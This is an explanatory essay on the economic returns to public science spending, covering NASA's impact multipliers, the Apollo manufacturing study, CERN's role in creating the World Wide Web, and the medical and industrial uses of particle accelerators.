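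Gross output is not a benefit, partly because it counts the same things more than once. The price of the cement is counted when the cement firm sells it and again in the price of the pyramid. Only $167 million of the $278 million is income. In the NASA study, labour income was $27.6 billion, not much more than the agency had spent.

The calculation also ignores that somebody else would have spent most of the $100 million if it had not gone to the pyramid. For this reason, the economist Molly Macauley, in Resources' *The Economic Value of Space Exploration*, called space jobs a cost to everyone who does not hold one. A cost-benefit analysis, which economists later applied to CERN's colliders, would count the $100 million as a cost and compare it with the pyramid's value to people.

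An input-output model also assumes that firms can find the extra workers and materials without diverting them from other customers. Estimates based on what happened around Apollo's contractors are far lower, at about 30 cents of local output per dollar spent, according to Universe Magazine's *How the space race of the 1960s influenced the American economy*.

The sensible way to use such a model is to compare NASA with some other use of the money. The Tauri Group, a consulting firm, did this for NASA in 2013 and found $2.60 of output per dollar spent on NASA, compared with an average of $2.30 for federal non-military spending and $2.00 for military spending. NASA's advantage over other civilian agencies was 30 cents of gross output per dollar, which may only mean that it spends less of its money on imports.

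Before turning to productivity, Evans's 1976 Chase study used an input-output model to simulate moving $1 billion to NASA from other federal programmes. Manufacturing gained a net 20,000 jobs, but national output, after inflation, stayed at $820.7 billion.

NASA's report for fiscal 2021 described its figures as in many ways conservative because the agency's overall impact was far greater (NASA 2022). The model does leave out the value of knowledge, which could be large. But an estimate is conservative only if it measures part of the benefit, and gross output doesn't measure benefit, since it would have been about as high if the same money had been spent on a pyramid.

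### The budget disputes of 2025 and 2026

A NASA brochure (2025) introduces the fiscal 2023 figures by saying "To invest in NASA is to invest in American workers". In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting NASA's budget from $24.8 billion to $18.8 billion for 2026 (NASA, *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary*, 2025). At $2.82 of output per dollar spent, the cut would have removed about $17 billion of output. Opponents of the cut could have quoted that number, but it assumes that nobody else would have spent the $6 billion.

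The request also raised spending on exploration from $7.7 billion to $8.3 billion while cutting NASA's total budget. The impact figures don't help Congress choose between, say, a lunar lander and a climate satellite, because the returns are nearly identical. Dividing output by spending in the 2023 study gives about $2.83 per dollar for the Moon to Mars campaign and about $2.84 for climate research.

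Congress rejected nearly all of the cuts in January 2026 and gave NASA $24.4 billion. In April the White House asked for a 23 percent cut for 2027. In May NASA's impact page still used the $75.6 billion figure for fiscal 2023, although earlier editions of the impact report had covered every second year. Jared Isaacman, the agency's administrator, made the economic case without a ratio, saying in a NASA statement about the agency's accounts that the fiscal 2025 budget "fuels economic growth". That budget was about a third larger than the one the White House had requested for 2026.

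## What Apollo spending did for American manufacturing

The Chase equation estimated NASA's effect from 15 yearly figures for the whole country. Comparing places gives economists far more evidence, because NASA's money went to some factories and not to others. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), an article in the American Economic Review, makes this comparison with manufacturing data from 1947 to 1992. The industries that received NASA's money grew a great deal but did not become measurably more productive. The article concludes that the programme had "only modest economic effects", both locally and nationally.

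The data cover 19 industries in 86 urban counties. Each observation is one industry in one county in one census year, such as electronics in Los Angeles County in 1967.

### Why the study uses Soviet technology

Comparing factories with and without NASA contracts would be misleading, because NASA was in a hurry and hired the most capable firms it could find, and those firms might have grown quickly anyway. Kantor and Whalley therefore needed to identify the factories a space race would favour without relying on NASA's choices.

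Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA assessments of Soviet space technology. The United States and the Soviet Union hardly traded or shared knowledge, so Soviet engineers chose a technology because spaceflight required it or because Soviet industry was good at it, not because an American firm was ahead. Kantor and Whalley took scientific terms from the assessments and measured by computer how often they appeared in American patents from before 1958. This gave each industry in each county a "space capability" score. They classified those scoring above the median as capable of space work before NASA existed.

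They then asked whether the capable places grew faster than the others once the space race began. Some of those places might have been booming for unrelated reasons, such as good universities, so they also measured the gap in industries that sold little to NASA, and subtracted it. The space industries were transport equipment, which includes aircraft and spacecraft, and electronics. Together they received 89 percent of NASA's spending on manufacturing contractors. Suppose that space industries grew by 90 percent in capable places and 40 percent elsewhere, while other industries grew by 30 and 20 percent. The estimated effect would be:

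(90 − 40) − (30 − 20) = 40 percentage points

The method assumes that the capable places were not already ahead. In the 1947 and 1954 censuses, their space industries showed almost no sign of a different trend from the comparison group's. After 1958 they received about $80 million more from NASA than the comparison group, in 1958 prices, so the score predicted where the money would go. A score based on NASA's own patents instead of Soviet technology gave similar results.

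The effect of military spending is harder to separate from NASA's. "Missiles" was among the most common terms in the CIA assessments, and the armed forces bought from many of the same industries as NASA, including chips for Minuteman. Kuziemko, Onorato and Naidu (2026) found in *The Cold War and the U.S. Labor Market* that military procurement raised manufacturing employment, so some of the growth credited to NASA could have come from military spending. Kantor and Whalley adjusted for military patents, local military spending and the number of defence-funded scientists, and their estimates barely changed. That is only partly reassuring, because patent records from the period miss many military inventions.

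### Bigger factories, but not more productive ones

Kantor said in an American Economic Association interview, *Technological spillovers* (2025), that the space industries in capable places expanded by about 35 to 50 percent in employment, capital and value added relative to other places and industries. Value added is a factory's sales minus the cost of its materials and other purchased inputs.

The gains lasted until the data end in 1992. NASA's continued spending is enough to explain the continued growth, since after 1972 the capable places were still receiving about $88 million more in contracts than the comparison group. The lasting gains therefore don't show that firms were still benefiting from what they had learned from Apollo.

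Value added did not grow faster than employment and capital combined, as it should have if the Moon programme had taught firms to get more out of the same workers and machines. The working-paper version of *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) estimated that productivity was about 4 percent lower during the space race and 2 percent lower afterwards. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the later one is precise enough to make a gain of more than about 4 percent unlikely. Other industries in the same counties did not benefit noticeably either.

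This measure of productivity is based on revenue, so it cannot separate how much a factory produces from the prices it charges. If a chip maker learns to produce a chip for a tenth of the cost and cuts its price to match, its revenue per worker may hardly change, and most of the benefit goes to its customers. This matters for Apollo because integrated circuits, which are probably its best claim to have helped the rest of industry, are the kind of product for which this method works worst.

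### Inventors moved towards space work

Growth around NASA's contractors could have reduced growth elsewhere. When NASA opened its Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, it could hire nearly all its technical and clerical workers locally, but only 10 percent of the 6,000 scientists, engineers and administrators came from the area.

To see whether this was part of a wider pattern, Kantor and Whalley used patents to track inventors' moves between counties from 1945 to 1992. They kept the half of inventors with the most patents and allowed for state taxes and the usual flow of people between each pair of counties. Inventors in space industries moved towards space-capable counties. When the destination's score was 10 percent higher relative to the origin's, the ratio of inventors who moved to those who stayed was about 3 percent higher during the space race and 7 percent higher afterwards. The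 larger later effect may mean that researchers take a long time to relocate.

When an engineer moves to Houston, output rises there and falls in the place she left, so migration makes local gains overstate national ones. (Hiring her also takes talent from other work, which is a loss even if she doesn't move.) But a contractor in one county also buys parts from factories in others, which makes local gains understate national ones. Kantor and Whalley estimated the net effect by checking whether a county's space industries did better or worse when the places it could easily trade with were space-capable. They found no clear effect in either direction and concluded that the local results were a reasonable guide to the national ones.

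The evidence on how space activity affected other regions is weaker than the rest. In one version of the calculation, space activity elsewhere reduced a county's value added after 1972 by about 10 percent, with a margin of error from a 25 percent loss to a 7 percent gain. In another version, the effect was zero. A sizeable loss to other regions is therefore still possible.

### Why the multiplier fell from 1.6 to 0.3

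Apollo was a poor economic stimulus, judging by the multiplier of about 0.3 that Whalley gave in the interview about the published article. At that rate, a dollar of NASA spending added about 30 cents to output. Florida State University, where Kantor teaches, compares this with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general.

Unlike NASA's input-output figures, factory data can give a multiplier below one. Factory data reflect the customers a contractor stopped serving when it took NASA's order, and they exclude parts the contractor bought from other suppliers.

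In their 2023 working paper, Kantor and Whalley estimated a multiplier of 1.6, close to the 1.8 they cited for other local government spending, and called the effects "meaningful" in the abstract. In the published abstract, and in the abstract on a later listing of the working paper, they called the effects "only modest". The finding on productivity did not change. The estimated growth is also much the same in both versions, so the difference probably comes from how they converted that growth into dollars.

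The working paper used this calculation:

multiplier = (growth in value added × average value added × ratio of output to value added) ÷ extra NASA spending

The numerator includes a ratio that converts value added into gross output, which double-counts materials. That ratio was a little over two for American factories at the time. Removing it would reduce 1.6 to about 0.75, so double-counting cannot be the whole explanation.

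The average also matters. The working paper used the mean for its whole sample, which runs to 1992, by which time American industry had grown considerably. In 1958 the average was $72 million. With that figure, and without converting to gross output, the working paper's own estimates give:

0.35 × $72 million ÷ $80 million ≈ 0.3

This may not be how Kantor and Whalley arrived at their new figure. Space industries were larger than average in 1958, at $113 million, and using that number gives about 0.5. But the same estimate of growth can support a multiplier well above or well below one. The lower figure is the one to use because it comes from the published work and is what one would expect from counting only value added.

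The working paper also reported a 77 percent rate of return, calculated from the same output estimates. That figure is inconsistent with a multiplier of 0.3, because if each dollar added much less output than the working paper estimated, the return must be much lower too.

### What the study leaves out

Kantor and Whalley measured the effects of NASA's contracts with private firms, but not of its spending at universities or its own research centres. In 1965 contractors employed 90 percent of the people working for NASA and universities only 1.7 percent, so the study covers most of the programme. But the universities and centres may have done more of the basic research, which might have the largest spillovers. Helper, Makan and Shoag (2026), in *Local Returns to Federal Innovation Investment*, found local gains around America's national laboratories and no detectable loss of productivity among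 the former collaborators of scientists who had moved to the laboratories.

The study also excludes everything outside manufacturing, such as satellite communications. *Old Space, New Space* (Gaetani and Whalley, 2026) found that the largest surge in space patents came in the 1990s, mostly after the manufacturing data end, and that satellites and communications drove it. It is hard to credit Apollo with much of this surge, because it followed decisions to give satellite companies radio frequencies and operating licences and coincided with growing demand from the internet and GPS. However, Gaetani and Whalley say their data cannot establish the cause.

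Benefits to other countries are also missing, and they could be large. In *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues estimate that the worldwide return on American nondefence research is about twice the domestic return. Much of the foreign gain goes to countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Any account of Apollo's worldwide effects should include these gains, even if Congress might reasonably ignore them when it sets NASA's budget.

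Kantor and Whalley regard their estimates as a lower bound because of these omissions. But they also left out the effects of the taxes or borrowing that paid for the programme, which could have reduced output elsewhere, so the true figure could be higher or lower than they estimate.

### How other public research can still pay well

The result is hard to reconcile with the high returns that Fieldhouse and Mertens found for nondefence research. Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025), in *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending*, also found large benefits. In 125 years of American data, public research spending raised productivity and GDP in the long run, even when it was unrelated to war, while the effects of other public investment faded sooner.

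The results differ partly because they measure different things. A multiplier of 0.3 describes extra output while the contracts are running, whereas Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated the yearly return on an accumulated stock of research. But that difference cannot explain why Fieldhouse and Mertens found higher productivity and Kantor and Whalley found none. Nor can the delay before research pays off, since Kantor and Whalley followed factories for more than two decades after the Moon landing. Some of the high returns may have come from other agencies, such as those that fund medical research, but NASA received most of the added money behind the estimate.

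The methods also differ in which spillovers they can detect. Kantor and Whalley compared counties with one another, so their method misses any gain that every county shared equally. If Apollo's orders made computers cheaper throughout the country, for example, factories everywhere would have benefited, but the comparison would not show it. Fieldhouse and Mertens followed the whole economy, so they would have picked up that gain. However, there was only one Apollo programme, so they cannot rule out from national data that something else raised productivity a decade later.

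Both results could therefore be right, but it would be surprising if Apollo's contracts had produced large national spillovers and no local ones. Kantor and Whalley cite a study of research funded by the Department of Energy in which just under half of the spillovers were local. If NASA's contracts had worked the same way, nearby factories should have become more productive.

A more likely explanation is that building spacecraft taught the rest of industry fairly little, and that the high average return comes mainly from more fundamental research, perhaps including some of NASA's own. In the American Economic Association interview, Kantor similarly describes the space race as an engineering feat that combined existing ideas and sped up their development, and says he would expect larger spillovers from funding basic science. Whalley advises judging such a programme by how much people value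 the mission itself, which for Apollo was sending someone to the Moon and bringing them back.

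## How much credit CERN deserves for the World Wide Web

Defenders of basic science often cite the World Wide Web, which, unlike Tang or Teflon, was invented at the institution they credit. Tim Berners-Lee, a physics graduate who worked as a programmer, designed it at CERN, wrote the first version there and persuaded his managers to give it away. It is much harder to say when something similar would have appeared without CERN, and whether it would have been free.

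### From memo to public domain

In March 1989 Berners-Lee gave his manager, Mike Sendall, a plan for keeping track of information about CERN's accelerators and experiments. In *Information Management*, Berners-Lee (1989) explained that CERN involved several thousand people, who typically stayed for two years, and that technical details were constantly getting lost, often because nobody could find what had been written down. He proposed a collection of linked notes that could grow without anyone being in charge of it. Sendall wrote "Vague but exciting" on his copy, according to CERN's *First outline of the World Wide Web*.

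For the next 18 months it was hardly a project. Berners-Lee recirculated the proposal in May 1990, according to W3C's *A Little History of the World Wide Web*, a timeline by his colleague Robert Cailliau. In September Sendall approved the purchase of a NeXT computer, an advanced workstation, and let Berners-Lee write the program. In November Berners-Lee and Cailliau submitted a more practical plan. Its budget, reprinted in Techdirt's *20 Years Ago Today* (2010), was for five people for six months, plus 80,000 (presumably Swiss francs) for computers, software and visits. They got less than that. *Reframing the Early History of the World Wide Web (1989–1995)* (Barcella, 2025), a study of CERN's recently opened archive, found that an average of 3.5 people worked on the Web in 1991.

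By Christmas 1990 Berners-Lee had a working server, which sends out pages, and browser, which fetches and displays them. Nicola Pellow, a student, wrote a text-only browser for people without a NeXT computer. In August 1991 Berners-Lee announced the software on internet discussion groups. The first American server started on 12 December 1991 at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC) in California, where the physicist Paul Kunz and his colleagues used it to give users anywhere access to a database of physics papers.

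On 30 April 1993 two CERN directors signed a statement giving up all of CERN's rights to the code for the basic browser, the server and the library both programs used. Some accounts, including those in the particle physics magazine Symmetry and *Unravelling the web* (2024), from the British research council STFC, date the release to 1994. That date may come from a later release. According to CERN's licensing page, it issued a new version of the server under an open-source licence in November 1994. Anyone could still use and change the code for free, but CERN kept the copyright so that nobody else could claim it. The date matters because the Web was still small in April 1993 and well behind a rival called Gopher.

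### What HTTP, HTML and URLs added

Berners-Lee invented neither the internet nor hypertext. The internet grew out of a US Defense Department network and could already move files between distant computers. Hypertext is text with links that a reader can follow. Ted Nelson coined the word in the 1960s, and Doug Engelbart built a working system in the same decade.

Each had a limitation that the other could help with. To get a file over the internet, a person had to know which computer held it and in which directory, and then fetch it with a separate program. Most hypertext systems kept everything in a single database, so a link could not lead to a document on another organisation's computer. Berners-Lee joined the two with three conventions:

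- A URL is an address for a single document anywhere on the internet. It gives the method for fetching the document, the name of the computer that holds it, and its location on that computer.
- HTTP is the procedure for fetching it. The browser sends a short request for the document and the server sends the document back. The two computers can be of different makes as long as both follow the procedure.
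- HTML is a way of marking up plain text to show which words are headings and which are links, with the URL that each link leads to. The browser decides how to display the result, so the same page works on an expensive workstation and a text terminal.

When a reader clicks on a link, the browser looks up the URL in the HTML, contacts the computer named in the URL, requests the page by HTTP and displays the response.

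Berners-Lee also left out a feature of earlier hypertext systems, which kept a record of every link so that none could point to a missing document, according to Time. On the Web, anyone can link to a page without telling its owner, and the owner can delete it without telling anyone, so readers sometimes get a "not found" message. Brian Carpenter (2016), who had run networking at CERN, recalled in the mailing-list discussion *The Rise and Fall of the Gopher Protocol* that hypertext specialists thought this design was broken. He thought it made the Web much easier to spread.

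Once Berners-Lee had a clear idea of what to build, the first version of the Web took only about three months, according to Scientific American's *The Mind Behind the Web*. Another programmer with the same idea could also have built it quickly, which makes it less likely that the Web would have arrived much later without him.

### What CERN supplied

CERN gave Berners-Lee an unusually good problem to solve. Visiting physicists brought their own computers, which often could not exchange files, and then went home to universities all over the world. A system for CERN therefore had to work on incompatible machines, over long distances and without central control. Such a system would suit almost anybody. Berners-Lee saw this at the time, calling CERN a "model in miniature" of what everyone else would soon be facing.

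CERN also gave Tim Berners-Lee a network and some users. Riordan (2022), in *Going global*, dates CERN's connection to the internet to January 1989, two months before Berners-Lee proposed the Web, and by 1990 the laboratory was the largest internet site in Europe. The Web's first popular use was the CERN phone book, which people could consult from any kind of computer.

Perhaps most importantly, Sendall let an employee spend time on something that was not his job. Cailliau, Pellow and a group of students were writing browsers for Macintosh and IBM personal computers, but Riordan says the work suffered from a lack of management support, so outsiders wrote the first widely useful browsers. The most important was Mosaic, by Marc Andreessen and Eric Bina at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. It put pictures on the same page as the text, and by September 1993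 it ran on ordinary personal computers.

CERN came closer to charging for the Web than its anniversary articles suggest. CERN Courier's *CERN’s ultimate act of openness* (2019) traces the free licence to the laboratory's founding Convention of 1953, which required CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. But Barcella found that CERN staff had spent months working out how to charge. In 1992 they considered asking companies that built Web software into their products to pay a fifth of the development costs, plus royalties. By early 1993 they had drawn up prices of 50 ECU per computer for the basic software and 50,000 ECU per site for the full source code (the ECU was the forerunner of the euro).

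Berners-Lee wanted the Web to be free, and says in *Why I gave the world wide web away for free* (The Guardian, 2025) that he convinced his managers. Cailliau gave a more practical explanation, saying that CERN had ways to spend money but no system for collecting fees, and that a paid Web would have had to compete with established commercial services. CERN deserves credit for the decision, though it seems to have made the Web free partly because it was poorly equipped to charge for it.

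Development of the Web soon moved away from CERN. Berners-Lee left in 1994 for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he founded the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) to oversee the Web's standards. That September, CERN and the European Commission proposed a project to develop the Web's core technology in Europe. But on 16 December CERN's governing council approved the Large Hadron Collider on a tight budget, so the laboratory stopped developing the Web and handed the project to INRIA, a French computing institute.

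Berners-Lee's memoir *This Is for Everyone* (2025) confirms that this suited him. Shears (2025), in a review of the book titled *Tim Berners-Lee*, quotes him as feeling that "the Web was outgrowing my institution" and would distract a physics laboratory. Shears also notes that others had already developed all the tools Berners-Lee needed. Carpenter's review, *This Review is for Everyone*, gives the example of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which seems to have had hyperlinks on a distributed system in the early 1970s. People outside CERN could evidently think of linking documents across computers, but in nearly twenty years the idea had not turned into anything like the Web.

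### Gopher and the other rivals

In the late 1980s, HyperCard, Apple's program for the Macintosh, let people build linked collections of text and pictures, but it did not link them across a network. WAIS searched databases over the internet but did not let authors link one document to another. Commercial services such as CompuServe in America and Minitel in France had many paying customers, but the company or telephone authority that ran each service controlled what was on it and how to charge for it.

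Gopher was the Web's most serious rival. A small team at the University of Minnesota released it in April 1991, four months before Berners-Lee announced the Web on the internet. Users picked items from a numbered menu, and each item led to a document, a search or another menu, perhaps on a computer in another country. Gopher was easy to use and install. In 1993, CERN's team presented a comparison that listed 455 Gopher servers, 113 WAIS servers and 62 Web servers.

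Lee argues in *Where Have all the Gophers Gone?* that Gopher was itself a form of hypertext, with links in menus rather than in documents. If Gopher had beaten the Web, the people who ran the servers would have organised the internet's contents, while authors posted their files. Broken links would have been easier to find and fix. Lee does not see the Web's success as inevitable, because the early text-only Web was not obviously better and programmers were soon adding graphics to Gopher too.

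The Web and Gopher might have merged. According to MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* (2016), Berners-Lee proposed a hybrid to Gopher's developers in March 1992. Their leader, Mark McCahill, looked at the Web, which had no graphics yet, and turned him down.

Early in 1993 the University of Minnesota announced that businesses would have to pay to use Gopher. Many of its users had contributed code for free and felt betrayed. Bob Alberti, one of the developers, told MinnPost that the fee "socially killed Gopher". The Web overtook Gopher in traffic in the spring of 1994, although Lee points out that traffic figures overstate the Web's use, because one page with pictures involves several files. Gopher also lost out because Mosaic was attractive, faster modems made pictures bearable, and Gopher's six developers also had to answer the university's computer helpline.

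If the Web had never existed, Gopher would have had a better chance of becoming an open standard than the commercial services, which had little reason to open their systems. Gopher's developers had published a description of how it worked, so other programmers could have written free versions. But users annoyed by the university's fee would have had no convenient free system to move to, so the university might have kept charging. Even publicly funded institutions did not automatically give software away. Minnesota charged for Gopher, and CERN had drawn up a price list for the Web.

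The Web had competitors, including Gopher and Hyper-G, an Austrian system that Gopher's developers thought was better than both Gopher and the Web. Carpenter believes that if NCSA had not written a portable graphical browser, somebody else soon would have. Another contributor to the same discussion asked whether that browser would have used HTML and HTTP. The question matters because a good browser for Gopher would have produced a rather different internet.

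### How many years CERN gained

*Pandora's Patch* (Lucas, 2025), the New Yorker's profile of Berners-Lee, calls him "the necessary condition behind everything from Amazon to Wikipedia". Taken literally, this means that without him there would still be no online shops or encyclopedias. The credit formula (yearly value × years brought forward × share of the cause) requires a more modest estimate.

In 1989, Berners-Lee wrote that in ten years there might be "many commercial solutions" to the problems he was describing. That would be about 1999, five or six years after the Web became popular. But he was trying to persuade CERN not to wait, so he had a reason to make the wait sound long. He later recalled expecting a rival product to "knock [the Web] out of existence" at any moment, which suggests a much shorter lead over competitors.

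A one-year delay is plausible if someone had quickly added pictures and links within documents to Gopher. A three-year delay allows time for rival systems to compete and for one to win. A five-year delay would mean that nobody built an equivalent until about 1998, although businesses had been free to use the internet since 1993 and personal computers were selling with faster modems from 1994. Three years seems a reasonable guess, and five seems generous to CERN.

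There is no reliable figure for the yearly value of the Web over its next-best alternative in the mid-1990s, so the figures below are based on an invented $10 billion a year. They are also based on the assumption that CERN and the outsiders who wrote browsers created the Web's lead over that alternative together, and that CERN deserves half the credit.

| Years brought forward | Value of the joint lead | CERN's half |
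|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 3 | $30 billion | $15 billion |
| 5 | $50 billion | $25 billion |

The yearly value matters even more than the number of years. The Web's early growth depended heavily on how many people had a computer and a fast enough modem, and those would have kept spreading without it. A similar network that started three years late, in 1996, would have had many more potential users and could have caught up quickly. In that case, most of the loss would have fallen in the 1990s, when the Web was worth far less than it is today. An advocate would prefer to use today's value, which might be a hundred times higher, but that would be correct if the late network had stayed three years behind until it stopped growing.

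### What openness was worth

The formula assumes that the late arrival would have been as good as the original. A network whose owner charged fees might have been worse for as long as it lasted, so openness needs a separate calculation:

value of openness = chance that a closed system would have won × yearly loss from its being closed × years it would have lasted

Suppose there was a one in four chance of a closed network that would have lasted ten years and cost $20 billion a year. The expected value of openness is then 0.25 × $20 billion × 10, or $50 billion. These numbers are also invented, but they show how openness could be worth more than a three-year lead even if a closed network was unlikely. To avoid counting the same benefit twice, the ten years should start only when the rival would have arrived.

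CERN's credit for the Web should be measured against a world in which CERN had not produced it at all. Comparing the free Web with one that CERN charged for could give CERN credit merely for not hindering its own invention. Meshed Insights' *WWW* (2013) argues that a patented Web would have stayed in the laboratory because Gopher was already so widely used. If so, the free licence decided which system won, and its value was only the Web's advantage over Gopher.

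In *30 years of a free and open Web* (Dinmore, 2023), Walter Hoogland, one of the two directors who signed the 1993 statement, says most people would agree that, apart from the Web itself, the release was the source of the Web's success. Hoogland is not a neutral judge, but Carpenter also considers the release more important than Mosaic. CERN's strongest claim may therefore be that it made a free system available just as the internet was opening to business and Gopher was starting to cost money. If CERN had waited another year or two, a company might have released its own system first. Berners-Lee finds it hard to imagine a big technology company giving the Web away as CERN did.

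### Whether the Web is an argument for particle physics

The physicist Chad Orzel, in *"CERN Invented the Web" Isn’t an Argument for Anything*, accepts the Web as an example of basic research paying off unexpectedly, but objects to using it to justify whatever particle physicists want to do next. Nobody at CERN expected the Web or knew what to do with it, so its success gives no reason to expect another. It also has no bearing on whether a billion dollars should go to one new collider or to a thousand smaller projects in other areas of physics. Orzel sees a case for the collider, which would push engineering and networking to their limits, and for the smaller projects, which would give more people a chance to stumble on something. He prefers the smaller projects, and admits that he works in a field that would get some of the money.

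A particle physicist who works at CERN replied in the comments that this was a straw man. The physicist had often had to justify the field's funding but had never used the Web that way or seen anyone else do so. Colleagues mentioned it only as an example of how scientists solve problems, and always when arguing for more money for all basic research. The physicist thought accelerator technology was a better spinoff argument for the field. Orzel agreed about accelerators but said he had heard the Web used this way countless times. He recalled that once, when he raised the return on investment in particle physics, someone asked him whether the Web wasn't good enough for him.

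They disagree about how often people make the bad argument, but neither defends it. Orzel may concede too much when he accepts the Web as an argument for basic research in general. The Web is a single case that people chose because it succeeded, and it used no discovery in physics. It came from a large organisation's need to manage its paperwork, and it would work just as well if every theory about particles were wrong. Satellite navigation, another commenter's example that the CERN physicist praised, is different because it would not work without general relativity.

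The best reply for particle physics is that CERN had an unusual need to share documents. Few other employers in 1989 had thousands of people across dozens of countries working on incompatible computers, and CERN did because its experiments were enormous. So the Web was less of a fluke than Orzel suggests, and a thousand small laboratories might never have needed it. But CERN's advantage depended on meeting the problem before everyone else. Technology companies now run much larger networks than any laboratory, so the next collider is less likely to be the first place such a problem arises.

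## Accelerators and particle detectors in medicine and industry

Orzel and the CERN physicist who disagreed with him about the Web both thought that accelerators made a better case for particle physics. Hospitals that treat cancer with beams use machines descended from the physicists' own equipment. But another reader of Orzel's post called the accelerator argument "totally bogus", writing that medical accelerators came out of nuclear physics, at a time when anyone who wanted the highest energies used balloons and mountaintops to study cosmic rays. The objection is right about only some of the machines.

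### How an accelerator works

A charged particle gains energy when it crosses a voltage. Very high voltages cause sparks, which limited early machines. Vretenar, in *Particle accelerators in the XXI century*, describes how Rolf Widerøe, a Norwegian doctoral student in Germany, avoided this problem in 1928. He connected a metal tube to a radio generator, whose voltage alternates between positive and negative. The voltage pulls the particle into the tube and reverses while it is inside, so the particle gains the same energy again on its way out. A row of such tubes, called a linear accelerator or linac, can accelerate particles to a high energy with a modest voltage.

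Ernest Lawrence read Widerøe's thesis at Berkeley and put the device between the poles of a magnet. The magnet bent the particles' path into a circle, so they kept returning to the same gap and gained energy each time. Lawrence's machine, the cyclotron, works because a faster particle travels round a proportionally larger circle:

time for one turn = 2π × mass ÷ (charge × magnetic field)

The formula does not include speed, so the voltage can alternate at a fixed rate until the particles approach the speed of light. A synchrotron, a later design for higher energies, keeps the particles in a ring of fixed size by strengthening the magnets as the particles gain energy. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's 27-kilometre ring, is a synchrotron.

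A single proton from the LHC carries only about a millionth of the energy needed to lift an apple one metre. Particle beams are useful because they deliver their energy to individual atoms. *Applications of low-energy accelerators* (Mondelaers, 2024) explains most of the uses by the way fast particles knock electrons out of atoms and collide with nuclei.

Removing an electron from an atom or molecule takes 5 to 25 electronvolts (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains by crossing one volt). A particle from a small accelerator has millions of electronvolts, so it can remove thousands of electrons. Molecules that lose electrons break into free radicals, which react with almost anything nearby. The radicals damage the DNA of cancer cells in a tumour and of bacteria on a surgical instrument. In plastic, they link long molecules together, which can make the material tougher.

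A hospital cyclotron makes radioactive isotopes by firing particles at nuclei, which can turn one element into another. An ion implanter fires atoms such as boron into silicon to change how well it conducts, and the depth at which they stop depends on the beam's energy. These machines work on the same principle but use different particles, energies and targets.

### How many there are

There is no exact count of the particle accelerators in operation. Mondelaers estimates about 45,000 and Vretenar about 40,000, while *Applications of Particle Accelerators* (2024), a lecture for a CERN school, and *The 2027-2034 Vision for Nuclear Physics in Canada* (2026) both put the number above 50,000. Mondelaers estimates that industry has over half of them and medicine about a third. These sources also give breakdowns by use, as do the International Atomic Energy Agency's *What is a Particle Accelerator?*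 and related pages.

| Use | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray treatment of cancer | over 15,000 | Vretenar |
| Ion implantation | about 12,000 | IAEA |
| Medical cyclotrons, mostly for isotopes | over 1,200 | IAEA |
| Synchrotrons | over 70 | IAEA |
| Nuclear and particle physics | under 0.5 percent, or fewer than about 225 | Mondelaers |

Physics accounts for a shrinking share of accelerators. According to *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018), the number of accelerators grew by about 1 percent a year in science between 1968 and 2014, compared with 6 percent in industry and 9 percent in medicine.

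Estimates of the money involved are less reliable. Vretenar cites a 2012 estimate of $5 billion a year for the medical and industrial market, which was then growing by more than 5 percent a year. The CERN school lecture gives the same figure for 2018, and the Canadian plan gives it for 2019. At 5 percent growth, the market would have reached about $7 billion by 2019, so the later sources probably repeat the old estimate with a new date. The Canadian plan also values the products treated with beams at more than $50 billion a year. That figure doesn't measure the benefit of accelerators, because the beam is one of hundreds of steps in making a chip.

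### Proton therapy

X-rays pass right through a patient and damage healthy tissue on both sides of a tumour. Protons slow down and stop, and they do most of their damage just before stopping. Mondelaers gives an approximate formula for the energy a particle loses in each centimetre, in millions of electronvolts:

energy loss ≈ 2 × density × charge² ÷ (speed ÷ speed of light)²

By this approximation, the loss rises 25-fold as a proton slows from half to a tenth of the speed of light, though the real rise is somewhat smaller. A doctor can therefore choose the beam's energy so that the peak falls inside the tumour, with almost no dose beyond it.

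In 1946, Robert Wilson, a physicist designing a cyclotron for Harvard, proposed treating cancer with protons. Berkeley treated its first patients in 1954 and Harvard in 1961, both with machines built for physics. According to *Medical Applications* (2016), treatment generally started in adapted physics laboratories and later moved to purpose-built clinics.

The most direct transfer came from Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory near Chicago, whose first director had been Wilson. Its staff designed and built a small synchrotron for Loma Linda University Medical Center in California, which in 1990 became the first hospital with a proton machine powerful enough for deep tumours. The Belgian company IBA, which grew out of a university cyclotron centre, provided another route. It supplied the machine with which Massachusetts General Hospital began treating patients in 2001. Fermilab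 may have brought hospital proton therapy forward by several years, but probably by less than the eleven years between the two openings, because Loma Linda's success encouraged other hospitals to buy proton machines.

CERN contributed later, hosting a design study from 1996 to 2000 for a synchrotron that could accelerate both protons and carbon ions, which do more damage than protons at the end of their path. Treatment centres that opened in Pavia, Italy, in 2011 and Wiener Neustadt, Austria, in 2016 used the design. By then, Japanese doctors had been treating patients with carbon ions since 1994, and a centre in Heidelberg had opened in 2009 with technology from GSI, a German nuclear physics laboratory. CERN helped Italy and Austria get their centres, but Europe would have had carbon-ion treatment without its help.

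The value of this depends on how much better protons are than modern X-ray treatment, which varies by cancer. An American trial in 450 men with prostate cancer, reported in 2024, found no difference in tumour control or in bowel function after two years. In a trial of 440 patients with throat cancer, led by MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas and published in 2025, about 91 percent of the proton group were alive after five years, compared with 81 percent of the X-ray group.

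### PET scanners

A positron emission tomography (PET) scanner shows where the body is using a chemical such as sugar. A cyclotron makes a short-lived isotope, which chemists attach to the sugar before it is injected into the patient. Each nucleus that decays emits a positron, the antimatter counterpart of the electron. The positron soon meets an electron, and both vanish, producing two gamma rays that travel in nearly opposite directions. If two detectors on opposite sides of the patient fire within a few billionths of a second of each other, the decay happened somewhere on the line between them. A computer combines millions of these lines into a picture.

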